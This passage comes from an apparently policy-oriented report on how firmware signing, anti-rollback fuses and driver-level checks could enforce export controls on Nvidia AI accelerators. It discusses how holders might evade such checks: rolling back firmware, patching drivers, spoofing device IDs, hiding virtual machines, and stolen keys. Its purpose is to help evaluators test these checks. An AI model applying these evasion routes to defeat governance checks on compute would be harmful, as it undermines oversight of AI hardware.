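2. The driver passes the package to the secure monitor, which computes the image's SHA-256 hash and checks the signature with a stored public key.
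3. The secure monitor compares the version with a counter and rejects anything that is not newer.
4. It writes the image to the microcontroller's memory, locks that memory against changes, and updates the counter.

Without the lock, an attacker could let the secure monitor approve a genuine image and then overwrite it before the microcontroller started.

Hasan assumes an attacker who fully controls the operating system and its drivers but has no physical access and cannot compromise the secure monitor. That assumption fits malware on a phone. The holder of an export-controlled chip has physical access and may also control the secure monitor, so FAARM would not protect against them unless the verification took place inside the accelerator.

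In the tests, the unprotected system accepted altered firmware in all 50 attempts and outdated firmware in all 50. With FAARM it accepted none, and it still loaded genuine firmware every time. FAARM also blocked attempts to overwrite an image after verification. Over 100 runs, it took an average of 1.56 milliseconds, with 1.34 for the hash and signature check and 0.22 for the lock. Hasan compares this with a typical GPU start-up time of more than 100 milliseconds.

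However, Hasan simulated the privilege levels in software on Google Colab, an online programming service, and kept the version counter in an ordinary file. The tests used no Mali GPU, so the perfect scores show only that the simulated checks worked as written. A real chip might not be able to enforce the lock, and the timings would be different on a phone's processor. Hasan acknowledges that the design needs testing on hardware, and that a software-only lock couldn't fully prevent tampering while the device loses and regains power.

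The published procedure also has two problems. First, it accepts only a version number higher than the last one it accepted, so if the first start sets the counter to 7, the device would refuse version 7 at the next start. It should also accept an equal number. Second, it hashes the image before writing it to protected memory, which is safe only if the kernel can't change the image between those two steps. The boot sequence described for Hopper avoids this problem by first copying the image out of the kernel's reach, but the published procedure has no such step.

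These mistakes are easy to make, and tests can easily miss them because a simulation may never restart the device or run the kernel on another core at the wrong moment. So a manufacturer's statement that its chip verifies signatures is not enough, and an evaluator should want a test on real hardware in which someone tries to change the image at each stage.

### What the thieves took from Nvidia in 2022

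In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms Hackers Stole Intellectual Property As DLSS Source Code Leaks Online* said the data reportedly included circuit diagrams, driver source code and details of firmware. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials*, Nvidia confirmed only that the attacker had taken employee credentials and some proprietary information.

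The thieves demanded a firmware update that would remove the cryptocurrency mining limiter from every RTX 30-series gaming card, and Nvidia refused. The limiter, which slowed mining, resembled a governance check on a small scale because it used Nvidia's software to restrict what owners could do with their own GPUs.

Lapsus$ then published about 20 gigabytes of data. Deepwatch quoted the group as saying that the archive contained confidential material on the GPU driver, "Falcon, LHR, and such". LHR is the mining limiter. The archive also contained two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates and what was needed to use them. One certificate had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted expired certificates for drivers, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Criminals soon used the stolen certificates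 to pass off malicious software as Nvidia's, including remote-access programs listed in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection*.

It would be easy to conclude that the thieves could also sign GPU firmware, but driver certificates and firmware keys belong to separate systems:

| | Driver certificate | GPU firmware key |
|---|---|---|
| What checks the signature | Windows, on the host | The GPU |
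| Why it trusts the key | An outside certificate authority vouches for Nvidia | Nvidia built a fixed value into the chip |
| What a thief could do | Make malware look like Nvidia's software | Write firmware that the GPU accepts |
| Who can withdraw trust | Microsoft, in Windows | Nvidia, if the chip has a way to revoke the key |

A certificate authority is a company that confirms who owns a signing key. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware* (2022), people trust a certificate because a certificate authority has signed it. A GPU doesn't use certificate authorities to check firmware, and it would reject firmware signed with a stolen driver certificate because it doesn't recognize the key. The stolen certificate also gives the holder of an export-controlled server little that administrator rights don't already provide, especially on Linux, where the holder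 can rebuild and load much of Nvidia's driver.

Revoking the driver certificate was slow but comparatively simple. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* reports that one of the leaked certificates was later revoked, and that Microsoft usually acts only after someone finds and reports malware. Replacing a stolen firmware key would be much harder because the chip would have to stop accepting the old one.

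Some indirect evidence suggests that Lapsus$ did not publish a GPU firmware key. Owners of gaming cards would have used one to sign edited VBIOS images, yet hobbyists still can't freely edit images for the RTX 30 and 40 series. But someone could have stolen a key and kept it secret. A government with Nvidia's firmware key would have good reason to use it quietly, and the signatures would look valid to a verifier. The verifier could still notice an unknown firmware hash in an attestation report, unless the altered firmware also controlled the reporting.

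The leaked source code may be more useful to an attacker than the certificates were, because it would undo the protection Nvidia gets from encrypting firmware, at least for the versions it covers. Bugs in old Falcon code are also useful to an attacker who can still get a GPU to load that code.

### Faster code-breaking and faster bug-finding

PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's AI model Claude had helped factor an 896-bit RSA number. Anyone who factors a public RSA key can work out the private key and use it to sign firmware. Nvidia's known RSA firmware keys are 3,072 bits long, and the difficulty of factoring grows much faster than the length of the key.

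For the best published method for large numbers, the work needed to factor *n* grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln *n*)<sup>1/3</sup> × (ln ln *n*)<sup>2/3</sup>)

The formula is incomplete, so it is better for comparing two key sizes than for estimating the cost of factoring either one. Going from 896 to 3,072 bits multiplies the work by about 2<sup>57</sup>, or 10<sup>17</sup>. If the cost of factoring halved every year, it would take 57 years for a 3,072-bit key to become as cheap to factor as an 896-bit key is today. Factoring also doesn't help against the elliptic-curve signatures that some Blackwell chips appear to use.

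This calculation would fail if a person or an AI model found a fundamentally better method. Nobody can reliably predict when that will happen, so a manufacturer designing a chip for ten years of use should want a second signature algorithm in reserve. For chips on the market now, mistakes in the code around the algorithm are a more immediate concern. AMD's processors also used RSA, and Google's researchers got past it without factoring anything.

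Finding such mistakes takes skilled people a long time, and AI can shorten it. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose people find a usable flaw in a particular check at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that the check is still unbroken after *T* years is

*P* = *e*<sup>−*λT*</sup>

With one discovery expected every ten years, *λ* is 0.1 per year, and the check has a 61% chance of lasting five years. If AI made the search four times as fast, *λ* would be 0.4 and the chance would fall to 14%. These rates are invented, and the model applies only if there are flaws to find. Small boot code that has been carefully proved correct might contain none that matter.

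The Tegra X1's flaw became public about three years after Nvidia introduced the chip, AMD's about eight years after its first Zen processors, and the Tegra X2's about nine years after that chip's introduction. These cases give only a rough sense of how long a typical product lasts, because they include only products that somebody broke. The people who found these flaws chose to publish them, but a smuggler or an intelligence agency might have found the same flaws earlier and kept them secret.

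Manufacturers can use the same AI tools, and they also have the full source code and chip design. This may well keep them ahead of attackers on firmware they can update, but they can't update a boot ROM. If Nvidia found a flaw in the Hopper boot ROM next year with a much better tool, it would still have no way to repair an H100 that left the factory in 2023. Improvements in bug-finding after a chip is made therefore help attackers more than they help protect that chip's root of trust.

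In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a harder case, in which the chip's holder is a state determined to hide what it is doing. They think such a state could probably get around security features built into AI chips until researchers make substantial progress, and they warn that insecure chips may need replacing. They recommend publishing secure boot designs openly and having companies and intelligence agencies try to break them. For a boot ROM, this testing is most useful before manufacture, while Nvidia can still change the code.

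## Test whether old firmware still runs

A chip's holder may be able to remove a governance check by rolling back to firmware that Nvidia released before the check existed. The holder wouldn't need to find a flaw in the signing, because Nvidia's signature on the old version stays valid even if Nvidia no longer wants anyone to run it.

A holder can sometimes benefit from going back to an older version even if it contains the check. Suppose version 5 introduces a location check but has a bug that lets the host interfere with it, and version 6 fixes the bug. A holder who returns to version 5 can then exploit the bug. Nvidia would therefore have to retire old versions after every serious fix, as well as when it first adds the check.

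### How fuses retire old versions

The usual defence gives each firmware image a security version, *v*, and stores the oldest acceptable version, *f*, in fuses inside the chip. The chip runs the image only if

*v* ≥ *f*

and *f* can rise but never fall.

Nvidia calls this ratcheting. Its fullest public description, Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, concerns the DRIVE computers for cars. Nvidia's *Version Control and Anti-Rollback* (2026) still lists the feature in the current DRIVE software. At start-up, a DRIVE computer compares the two numbers:

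- If *v* is lower than *f*, the computer stops loading the image and begins a recovery process.
- If they are equal, it runs the image.
- If *v* is higher, it runs the image, and Nvidia recommends raising *f* to match.

The signature covers the file's version number, so a holder can't relabel version 4 as version 5 without invalidating the signature.

Software can change a fuse bit from 0 to 1 but can't change it back. This rules out ordinary binary counting, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) would mean changing two bits from 1 to 0. The fuses that a DRIVE computer can update after sale instead use up one bit for each step, so 3 is 00111, 4 is 01111 and 5 is 11111.

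DRIVE chips also have fuses that Nvidia sets on the production line, and Nvidia says software cannot program them. For Nvidia's own firmware, *f* is the sum of the factory value and the value added later. A similar arrangement would suit a governance check, because Nvidia could set the factory value before a customer received the chip.

The rule also needs trustworthy code to apply it. On DRIVE, the program that loads an image can compare the numbers before the image runs, or the image can compare them itself after it starts. A self-check is weaker because it is part of the old version, so it works only if Nvidia included it before releasing that version. A bug that takes effect before the check finishes might also let an attacker bypass it.

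The older DRIVE guide describes only a self-check for the firmware on Falcons, which Nvidia's GPUs also contain. It lists the loader's check as "to be determined", but later states that the bootloader makes the comparison. An evaluator should ask Nvidia which code makes the comparison on its data-centre GPUs.

Chips may also have too few fuses to give every program its own counter. Nvidia's *Rollback Protection* describes how Jetson, its range of small computers for robots and similar devices, handles this. The fuses protect one signed configuration file, which lists the minimum version of each program loaded later. To retire an old version of a program, the device maker raises that program's minimum in the file and the file's own security version. Once the fuses match the file's new security version, the chip rejects older copies of the file.

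In a demonstration, Nvidia tries to downgrade a Jetson's start-up firmware from version 3 to version 1. The old firmware installs, but at the next start the device stops and reports that it found version 1 instead of version 3. An evaluator therefore has to restart a device after a downgrade to find out whether the old firmware runs.

### A check that arrives in security version 5

Suppose Nvidia adds a location check in security version 5, and the fuse value on existing GPUs is 3. Versions 3, 4 and 5 all satisfy the rule. A holder who has installed version 5 can go back to version 4 and lose the check. Raising the fuse value to 5 stops versions 3 and 4 from starting, but each GPU has its own fuses, so the result depends on that GPU's history:

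| GPU | History | Fuse value | Can it run version 4, without the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The holder never installed version 5 | 3 | Yes |
| B | The holder installed version 5, but nothing raised the fuse value | 3 | Yes |
| C | The holder installed version 5, which raised the fuse value | 5 | No |
| D | Nvidia made the GPU later and set the fuse value in the factory | 5 | No |

GPU B may look properly updated because it runs the newest firmware. A device can end up in this state in several ways.

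On both DRIVE and Jetson, fuses can be updated in the field only if the device maker has first burned a separate opt-in fuse. According to the DRIVE guide, only software enforces this choice. The DRIVE software also checks two supply voltages and the chip's temperature before burning any fuses. If any of these is unsuitable, the computer continues to start and tries again next time. The holder controls the power and cooling, so a governance check shouldn't rely on these conditions eventually being right.

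Backup copies can also keep the fuse value low. Many devices keep two copies of their firmware so that one can take over if an update to the other fails. DRIVE and Jetson raise the fuse value only to the version of the older copy, because a higher value would make the backup useless. If the second copy on GPU B were version 3, the same policy would leave the fuse value at 3.

### Release numbers and security versions

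The fuse rule compares security versions, which are usually separate from release numbers. A manufacturer changes the release number with every release, but it needs to change the security version only when it wants to be able to block all older firmware.

Nvidia's published code for managing its servers stores these values separately. Each firmware image has separate fields for its release name, a number used to compare releases, and its security version. The minimum acceptable security version has its own field. Intel's network cards also have a security revision and a separate minimum security revision, which can never decrease.

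This can leave a gap in a governance check. Suppose releases 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 all have security version 4, and Nvidia adds a location check in release 2.2. Any fuse value that blocks 2.1 also blocks 2.2. A holder could therefore avoid the check by going back to 2.1, even if the GPU's anti-rollback fuses work.

Manufacturers normally raise the security version to retire vulnerable firmware. Nvidia's DRIVE guide says Nvidia may raise its own security version when someone finds a loophole, depending on how serious it is. Firmware that lacks a location check has no loophole in the ordinary sense, so Nvidia might not raise the version for it. A regulator that wanted to block such firmware would need to require the increase in the rule. An official could also ask Nvidia for a table of the security version of every release, and check that no release without the governance check has the same version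 as one that includes it.

### What the open driver code shows about Ampere

Nvidia has published much less about ratcheting on its data-centre GPUs than on its computers for cars and robots. Some of the best evidence about the GPUs is in the code of Nova, an open-source Linux driver.

Courbot, an Nvidia engineer, wrote the driver code that reads version fuses on Ampere GPUs. It covers the GSP, SEC2 and video decoder engines. Each engine has 16 version registers, and the driver uses a number in the firmware's header to select one. A patch to this code, *gpu* (Courbot, 2025), defines 16 bits of version data in each register.

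The driver finds the level from the highest bit set to 1. If a register starts with *z* zeros, then

*f* = 16 − *z*

The 16-bit value 0000000000000111 starts with 13 zeros, so *f* is 3. Burning another bit can raise *f* or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. The highest possible level is 16.

A firmware image can carry several signatures, each with a version number. Another part of the driver, in the Linux kernel code for handling firmware images, uses the level and these version numbers to select a valid signature. It copies that signature into the image and passes the image to the GPU. It also tells the boot ROM which program it is loading.

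The code shows that Ampere GPUs have version fuses and that the driver has to take them into account, but it does not include the enforcement itself. If only the driver compared the firmware version with the fuses, a holder could remove the check. The boot ROM almost certainly makes its own comparison, because otherwise the driver would have little reason to pick a signature that matches the fuses. However, the boot ROM's code is not public, and neither are the fuse values on GPUs that Nvidia has sold. Those values matter because a GPU with every version fuse still at 0 would accept any signed firmware version, however well the boot ROM enforced the rule.

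GSP-RM, where Nvidia might put a location check, raises a further difficulty, because Ampere's boot ROM verifies it only indirectly, through Booter. The kernel code requests both files by the same release number, so an old release comes with its own old Booter. To block an old GSP-RM, Nvidia would have to do two things:

1. Raise the fuse value for Booter, so that the boot ROM rejects the old Booter.
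2. Make the new Booter reject the old GSP-RM.

Without the first step, the holder could load the old Booter and old GSP-RM together. The second step is needed because the new Booter might otherwise start the old GSP-RM. Jetson's configuration file solves the same kind of problem, but the Nova code doesn't show whether Booter compares versions.

The kernel code also mentions an exception for development hardware, which may not need signed firmware. If the exception applies to chips that an outsider could buy or steal, neither signatures nor version fuses would protect a check on those chips. Nvidia should be able to say how many such chips exist and who has them.

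Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that matter most for export control, may well have similar counters, but the Ampere code doesn't prove it. According to the Linux kernel documentation, they start from the FSP and not through the Ampere sequence, so they need separate evidence.

### Two documented limits on Hopper systems

Nvidia's documents contain two statements about downgrading Hopper systems that appear to conflict.

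The first is a note in Nvidia's compatibility list for Secure AI, its name for confidential computing on GPUs. If a customer uses Secure AI with HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, going back to 1.7.1 or earlier "is not supported". An official could easily read this as evidence of an anti-rollback fuse.

The second is *Forcing a Firmware Downgrade*, a chapter in Nvidia's firmware guide for the DGX H100 and H200. An administrator turns on a setting in the management controller, installs the older package and turns the setting off. Nvidia updated the guide in July 2026 and kept the chapter. The guide for the Blackwell-based DGX B200 also lists one in its table of contents (Nvidia, 2025).

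An administrator can switch off the DGX restriction, so it is a software setting. Switching it off to install older firmware could bring back old vulnerabilities. Nvidia's *Version 25.12.2*, the notes for one DGX H100 and H200 release, lists security fixes to the management controller's bootloader, and an older package would lack those fixes. But changing the setting couldn't lower a fuse value. If a component's fuses blocked the old version, the administrator might install it and then find that the component wouldn't start.

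The HGX limit is probably a support policy. The note doesn't mention fuses or security versions, and it applies only to customers who use Secure AI, whereas a fuse would normally apply regardless of how the customer used the GPU. A support policy would also fit Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, which make 1.8.0 the minimum firmware for confidential computing on the H100 and H200, so a customer who went back to 1.7.1 would have an unsupported combination.

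Nvidia wrote that rollback was unsupported, not just that Secure AI needed 1.8.0, so the update may make a change that the firmware can't undo. That change could be a raised fuse value or just a new format for stored settings. Until Nvidia explains the note, an official shouldn't count it as evidence of anti-rollback protection.

A downgrade can fail for reasons unrelated to security. Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps* for the DGX B200 warns that some older and newer VBIOS versions use incompatible data structures. A direct update from one to the other might fail, so the administrator has to install an intermediate version first. A tester who tried to go directly from a new version to an old one might hit the same incompatibility and wrongly conclude that a fuse had blocked the downgrade.

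Nvidia documents a minimum security version for the external root-of-trust chips on its network switch trays. According to the manual for the trays' management controller, the reported minimum is the lowest version that anyone can install. An administrator can raise the minimum or revoke old signing keys. The components covered are the management controller, a processor, a programmable chip and the switch chips, but not GPUs. In the manual's example, the minimum is 1, and the chip accepts 7 of 64 possible keys.

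| Product | Documented limit | Where the limit comes from |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, Jetson | Rejects images below the fuse value | Fuses, if the device maker has turned the feature on |
| Nvidia switch trays | Has a minimum security version | The external root-of-trust chip |
| HGX Hopper 1.8.0 with Secure AI | Rollback to 1.7.1 or earlier is unsupported | Probably support policy |
| DGX H100 and H200 | An administrator has to force a downgrade | A setting in the management controller |
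| DGX B200 | Some VBIOS updates need an intermediate version | Incompatible data structures |

The switch-tray design also depends on an administrator choosing to raise the minimum. Intel's network cards give their owners a similar choice, and Intel advises raising the minimum only if the owner is certain they won't need an older version. These products protect owners from downgrades by someone else. The holder of an export-controlled GPU might later benefit greatly from being able to downgrade it, so for a governance check Nvidia's firmware would have to raise the minimum without the holder's approval.

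### GPUs that customers already own

Nvidia can't use fuses to force a new check onto GPUs it has already sold. Raising the fuse value requires running new firmware on the GPU, and the holder decides whether to install it. A holder who never installs it keeps the old fuse value and can run the old firmware indefinitely.

Nvidia can block old firmware only in the factory. If it introduced a check next year, it could give every new GPU a fuse value that ruled out earlier firmware. The number of unprotected GPUs would then stop growing, but the existing ones would remain in use until they failed or became too slow to be worth the electricity.

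How long the problem lasted would depend on how fast sales grew. If Nvidia sold the same number of GPUs each year and each worked for six years, a third of working GPUs would have the new fuse value two years after the check was introduced. If sales doubled every year, about three quarters would have it. Smugglers could still look for older GPUs, which might become more valuable because they lacked the check.

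Customers can have good reasons to update their firmware. For example, a company needed firmware 1.8.0 to use Nvidia's August 2025 release for confidential computing on the H100. If a later release contained a location check and raised the fuse value, the company would get both changes along with the feature it wanted. A smuggler who only wants to train models would have little reason to update for confidential computing.

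A government could also make the update a condition of future export licences, and a remote verifier could reject GPUs that report old firmware. Both measures would pressure a company that expects to buy more chips, but not a holder who has stopped reporting and buys from smugglers.

An exporter should therefore record the fuse value of each GPU before shipping it. If a buyer later claims that an H100 can't run firmware that lacks the location check, the exporter will have evidence of which firmware that GPU could run when it shipped.

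### What raising the fuse value costs

Nvidia can raise a counter only a limited number of times:

| Product and firmware | Type of counter | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| DRIVE, Falcon firmware, set in the factory | 2 or 3 bits, ordinary binary | 3 or 7 |
| DRIVE, Falcon firmware, raised after sale | 16 bits, one per step | 16 |
| Ampere GPU, each version register | 16 bits, one per step | 16 |
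| Jetson, main configuration file | 128 bits, one per step | 128 |

The firmware guide for the DGX H100 and H200 lists seven releases, numbered 24.09 to 26.07, which apparently stand for September 2024 to July 2026. That is about one release every three and a half months. If every release raised the same 16-step counter, the counter would run out in a little under five years. But most releases wouldn't need to raise it, and different programs can use different counters. Sixteen steps should be enough for an accelerator's working life if Nvidia saves them for serious fixes and new governance checks.

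Revoking a signing key is another way to retire old firmware. Nvidia's *Revoke a Fused PKC Key* explains that its IGX industrial computers accept three public keys and the owner can revoke all but the last. Revoking a key blocks everything signed with it, including versions the owner still wants. Because only two keys can be revoked, revocation is better kept for a stolen key than used for routine updates.

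A failed update is a more immediate danger. If the fuse value rises before the new firmware has started successfully, the GPU may have no working version that it will accept. Nvidia warns that a heavy workload during a DGX B200 update can leave a component unusable. It is safer to install the new firmware in both copies, start the GPU from it successfully, and only then raise the value. Until the value rises, the holder can still go back to the old firmware, so the new firmware should raise it automatically rather than leave that step to an administrator.

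An attacker could also set the value higher than any existing firmware version, which would make the chip reject all existing firmware. DRIVE guards against this by disabling further fuse changes before the operating system takes over, if the device maker has turned on its security mode. An attacker who could raise the value across an AI data centre might permanently disable thousands of GPUs, so the GPU should accept a new value only from firmware that Nvidia has signed.

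Nvidia's release notes for the DGX GB300 list recovery firmware as a separate signed package. If a recovery image's security version is below the new fuse value, the image will no longer start when a technician needs it. If Nvidia exempts recovery images from the version rule to avoid this, a holder may be able to run an old image without the check. Nvidia would do better to release a new recovery image before it raises the fuse value.

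Blocking old firmware also burdens honest customers. Because GSP-RM has to match the rest of the driver, blocking an old GSP-RM also blocks the old driver. A laboratory that had tested its software on that driver would have to test it again on a newer one. New firmware also has faults of its own. With HGX Hopper 1.6.0, a GPU could disappear from the server's internal connection, which Nvidia fixed in 1.7.0. A customer who ran into this fault before the fix might well have wanted to return to an older version.

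Staying on an old driver has its own costs, such as the failed attestations that Nvidia reported on Hopper GPUs with repaired memory.

Nvidia could reduce the disruption by publishing a release with the check and raising the fuse value a few months later. Customers would have time to test the release and report faults, but holders could remove the check during those months. For a check meant to last for years, it seems reasonable to accept a short delay so that fewer GPUs break, provided that the rule sets a date for raising the value.

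### How a laboratory could test a GPU

A laboratory working with Nvidia can test whether old firmware still runs, which the documents leave unclear. It needs at least two GPUs of the same model, one with a fuse value below the new security version and one whose fuse value Nvidia has raised to that version. Raising the value is permanent, so the laboratory can't use one GPU for both parts of the test.

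The laboratory installs the same old release on both GPUs and restarts them. If the release runs on the first GPU but not on the second, the fuse value is very likely the cause. If it runs on neither, the release may be incompatible with the board or with other firmware on it. As a further control, the laboratory can install another old release whose security version is still acceptable, which should run on both GPUs.

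| Result on the GPU with the raised value | What it means |
|---|---|
| The installation tool or management controller refuses the old release | The refusal may be a setting that the holder can change, so the GPU itself remains untested |
| The old release installs and runs | The fuses don't protect this program |
| The old release installs, but the GPU reports a version error and doesn't run it | The protection probably works for this program |
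| The installation or restart fails with some other error | The cause may be an incompatibility, and the laboratory needs the other GPU's result to interpret it |

The laboratory must repeat this test on every program that could let a holder avoid the check, because each may have its own counter or none. On Hopper and Blackwell, these programs include the VBIOS, the FSP's firmware, the FMC and GSP-RM. The laboratory should also test the recovery image, the backup copy, and combinations of programs from old and new releases.

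Nvidia should supply one GPU whose fuse value was raised at the factory and another whose value was raised by an ordinary customer update. If only the factory GPU rejects the old firmware, the check may be secure on future shipments but not on GPUs that customers have updated.

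## Assume the host driver can be patched

Signatures and version fuses protect only the code that the GPU verifies before running it. The GPU doesn't verify the host driver, which the chip's holder can change.

Nvidia has nevertheless used driver software to restrict what people can do with GPUs they own, mostly to separate its cheaper GeForce gaming cards from its professional products. Users got around three of these restrictions, each with a different kind of change:

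| Restriction on GeForce cards | Kind of change | Time until a public workaround | What Nvidia did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of videos encoded at once | Altered decision | Probably about two years | Raised the limit from 2 to 12 |
| Sharing a GPU between virtual machines | False identity | Less than a year for the newest cards, about five years for the oldest | Kept the restriction |
| Running inside a virtual machine | Hidden environment | Six days | Widened the detection, then dropped it in 2021 |

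### The cap on video encoding

Many Nvidia GPUs contain NVENC, a separate circuit that compresses video. According to Nvidia's *NVENC Application Note*, the hardware can work on several videos at once and loses almost no time switching between them. But Nvidia allows only 12 encoding sessions at a time on GeForce cards, while most professional cards have no fixed limit. Techgage called uncapped encoding a lesser-known perk of Nvidia's Quadro workstation cards.

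The cap covers the whole computer, so adding a second GeForce card doesn't raise it. In *Session count limitation for NVENC*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user with four GPUs in one machine could start only two sessions, the limit at the time. A GPU can't ordinarily count the sessions on other GPUs, which suggests that the host counts them.

Another user in the thread recalled that driver 334.21 had allowed extra sessions with a special licence key, and that a newer driver had replaced the key with the cap. Nvidia released driver 337.88 in May 2014, so the cap probably dates from around that year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public software, dates a patch that removed the cap to July 2016. The patch altered the driver's check on whether to start another session, and the encoder then ran the extra sessions.

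A reader of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* said that each driver update removes the patch. However, Sims's *Nvidia GeForce users can now encode more simultaneous streams* reported in 2023 that the developers were still supporting the latest drivers.

Nvidia has gradually relaxed the cap. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) recorded the first increase, from two sessions to three. The limit rose to five in March 2023 and later to eight. In December 2025, *Number of NVENC sessions* (Kayo33, 2025) reported a limit of 12, and staff at the video-software company vMix confirmed it on an RTX 5070. Nvidia did not announce several of these changes, so it is unclear whether the patch influenced them. Competition is another possible reason, since readers of Tom's Hardware pointed out that Intel's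 cards had no cap.

### Virtual GPUs and a false identity

Nvidia's vGPU software lets a company run many remote workstations on a few shared cards, but Nvidia supports it only on selected data-centre and professional products. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* reported that GeForce chips could do the same work but that software locked the feature.

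The software on the host recognised supported cards by their device ID. *Hack allows unlocking GPU virtualization functionality on consumer NVIDIA cards* (Subramaniam, 2021) describes a workaround from April 2021 that substituted the ID of a supported card with the same features. It worked on Linux but not with Windows or VMware as the host system. The listed chips came from the Pascal, Turing and Ampere generations. The Pascal restriction had lasted five years, which is a long time, but perhaps not many people had tried to remove it, since few gamers needed to share a card between virtual machines.

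Open-IOV, a documentation project for GPU virtualisation, mentions several newer versions. Nvidia has kept vGPU a professional product. In *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone asked whether GeForce owners might get it. A reply explained that vGPU needs software on both the host and the virtual machines, and that customers pay for a licence that covers the software and support.

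### A driver that would not start in a virtual machine

Passthrough gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine. GeForce owners wanted it so they could play Windows games on a Linux computer, but Nvidia officially supported it only on professional cards.

*NVIDIA GeForce 337.88 WHQL Driver Now Available* (Smith, 2014) reports that Nvidia released driver 337.88 on 26 May 2014. Starting with this version, the Windows driver did not start the GPU if it detected KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. On 1 June, Williamson (2014), in *[RFC PATCH] kvm*, proposed a way to hide KVM from the driver. Williamson, who worked for Red Hat, changed the program that creates the virtual machine, so nobody had to edit Nvidia's driver.

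Williamson's *Does my graphics card ROM support EFI?* (2014) reports that Nvidia called the problem an unintentional bug but had no plans to fix it. A later driver, 344.11, also reacted to a second set of signs that it was running in a virtual machine. Users could hide those too, but hiding them slowed the virtual machine. Williamson (2014) asked "Have we entered an arms race?" in *VFIO, OVMF, GPU, and You*, a conference talk that October.

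Nvidia began allowing passthrough on GeForce cards in 2021 with driver 465.89, which made the workaround unnecessary after nearly seven years. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* noted that the chips had always been capable of it. Nvidia may have been telling the truth about the original bug, although the wider detection in driver 344.11 makes that harder to believe. Either way, the driver relied on what the host reported about its surroundings, and the owner could change that report.

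These cases don't show how well Nvidia could defend a driver if it made a serious effort. It could scatter a check through the code, disguise it and change it in every release. That would slow down a volunteer, but the holder of thousands of AI accelerators could pay a team to work full-time on defeating the check.

### Why driver signing does not help

The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine. Microsoft's *Kernel-Mode Code Signing Requirements* states that since Windows 10 version 1607, Windows does not load new kernel drivers unless Microsoft has signed them. In principle, Windows should therefore reject an edited driver.

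In April 2026 Microsoft began extending this protection to drivers signed under an earlier programme. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy*, Windows first monitors which drivers a computer loads. It starts blocking drivers that break the policy only if the computer has gone long enough without needing one. An allow list exempts some drivers and publishers.

This protects a computer's owner from other people and was never meant to protect Nvidia or a government from the owner. Chappell, who writes about Windows internals, explains that a driver someone claims to have written only for their own computers could end up on everyone else's, perhaps as malware.

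Under its security rules, Microsoft doesn't generally treat an administrator who gains control of the kernel as having crossed a security boundary. Gabriel Landau, writing for the software company Elastic, quotes Microsoft's explanation that administrators are "considered part of the Trusted Computing Base", the part of a system that everything else has to trust. SC Media's *Windows Update takeover lets an attacker revive a patched flaw* reported criticism of this position from researchers at the security company SafeBreach, who found that an administrator could downgrade parts of the kernel. They were concerned about malware that obtains administrator rights, but the holder of an export-controlled server already has those rights.

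The holder can turn off Windows' signature enforcement, as driver developers do for testing. Signing also covers only the parts of a driver that run in the kernel, and much of Nvidia's software runs outside it as ordinary libraries. The holder can also use Linux, as most AI servers do, where the machine's administrator decides which drivers it accepts.

### Would the hardware do the work anyway?

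An assessor can test a restriction by imagining that someone has deleted the host code that enforces it. If the GPU would then do the forbidden work, a sufficiently motivated user will bypass the restriction. Patching the driver won't be enough if something inside the GPU would still prevent the work.

The RTX 4090 has restrictions of both kinds. Its chip contains three video encoders, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia enables all three on professional boards but only two on the 4090, and probably disables the third with fuses or signed firmware. Neither raising nor removing the driver's cap turns on the third encoder.

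Nvidia's published speeds show how much this matters. If each of *e* encoders processes *F* frames per second, the number of live videos at 30 frames per second that the card can handle is about

*n* = *eF* / 30

At 1920 × 1080 resolution, one RTX 4090 encoder processes 910 frames per second at the fastest setting in Nvidia's H.264 table and 211 at a slow, high-quality one. Ignoring other limits such as memory, this gives:

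| RTX 4090 | Fastest setting | High-quality setting |
|---|---|---|
| With the driver's cap | 12 videos | 12 videos |
| Two encoders, no cap | 60 videos | 14 videos |
| Three encoders, no cap | 91 videos | 21 videos |

A patched driver can reach the second row but not the third. At the high-quality setting, it allows only two more videos because the encoders are already almost fully used. A user on Nvidia's forum found a similar limit on a professional Quadro K4200. The card accepted 25 sessions, but its total speed of 240 frames per second left each with fewer than 10.

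The same patch would achieve nothing on data-centre GPUs such as the A100, H100 and B200, which NVIDIA states have no video encoder. The vGPU workaround is also limited by the hardware. According to NVIDIA's 2021 notice on passthrough, as reproduced by TechPowerUp, GeForce cards do not support SR-IOV, which lets one device present itself as several. A false device ID on the host can't create SR-IOV if the GPU's silicon or signed firmware doesn't provide it.

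Signed firmware has also held out against people who control the whole driver, as Nouveau's developers found with the clock speeds of Pascal cards.

One weakness of the test is that it doesn't predict how long a restriction will last or how many people will remove it. The passthrough restriction lasted six days against one experienced developer, but many GeForce owners probably never heard of the workaround. For export control, the number of GPUs matters more than the number of people, because a single smuggling network might hold thousands of GPUs.

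### What a company risks with a patched driver

A gamer has little to lose by running an altered driver, but a cloud company with 10,000 accelerators has to keep them working and secure for the customers who depend on it.

Updates are the problem that recurs most regularly. NVIDIA's notes for one branch of its vGPU software list security updates in February, June and July 2024. A company using a patched version would have had to adapt and test the patch three times in six months, or leave known vulnerabilities open. Sims also warned that nobody could know how long outside developers would keep the encoding patch up to date. A company could employ its own developers, but then more people would know about the patch and might report it.

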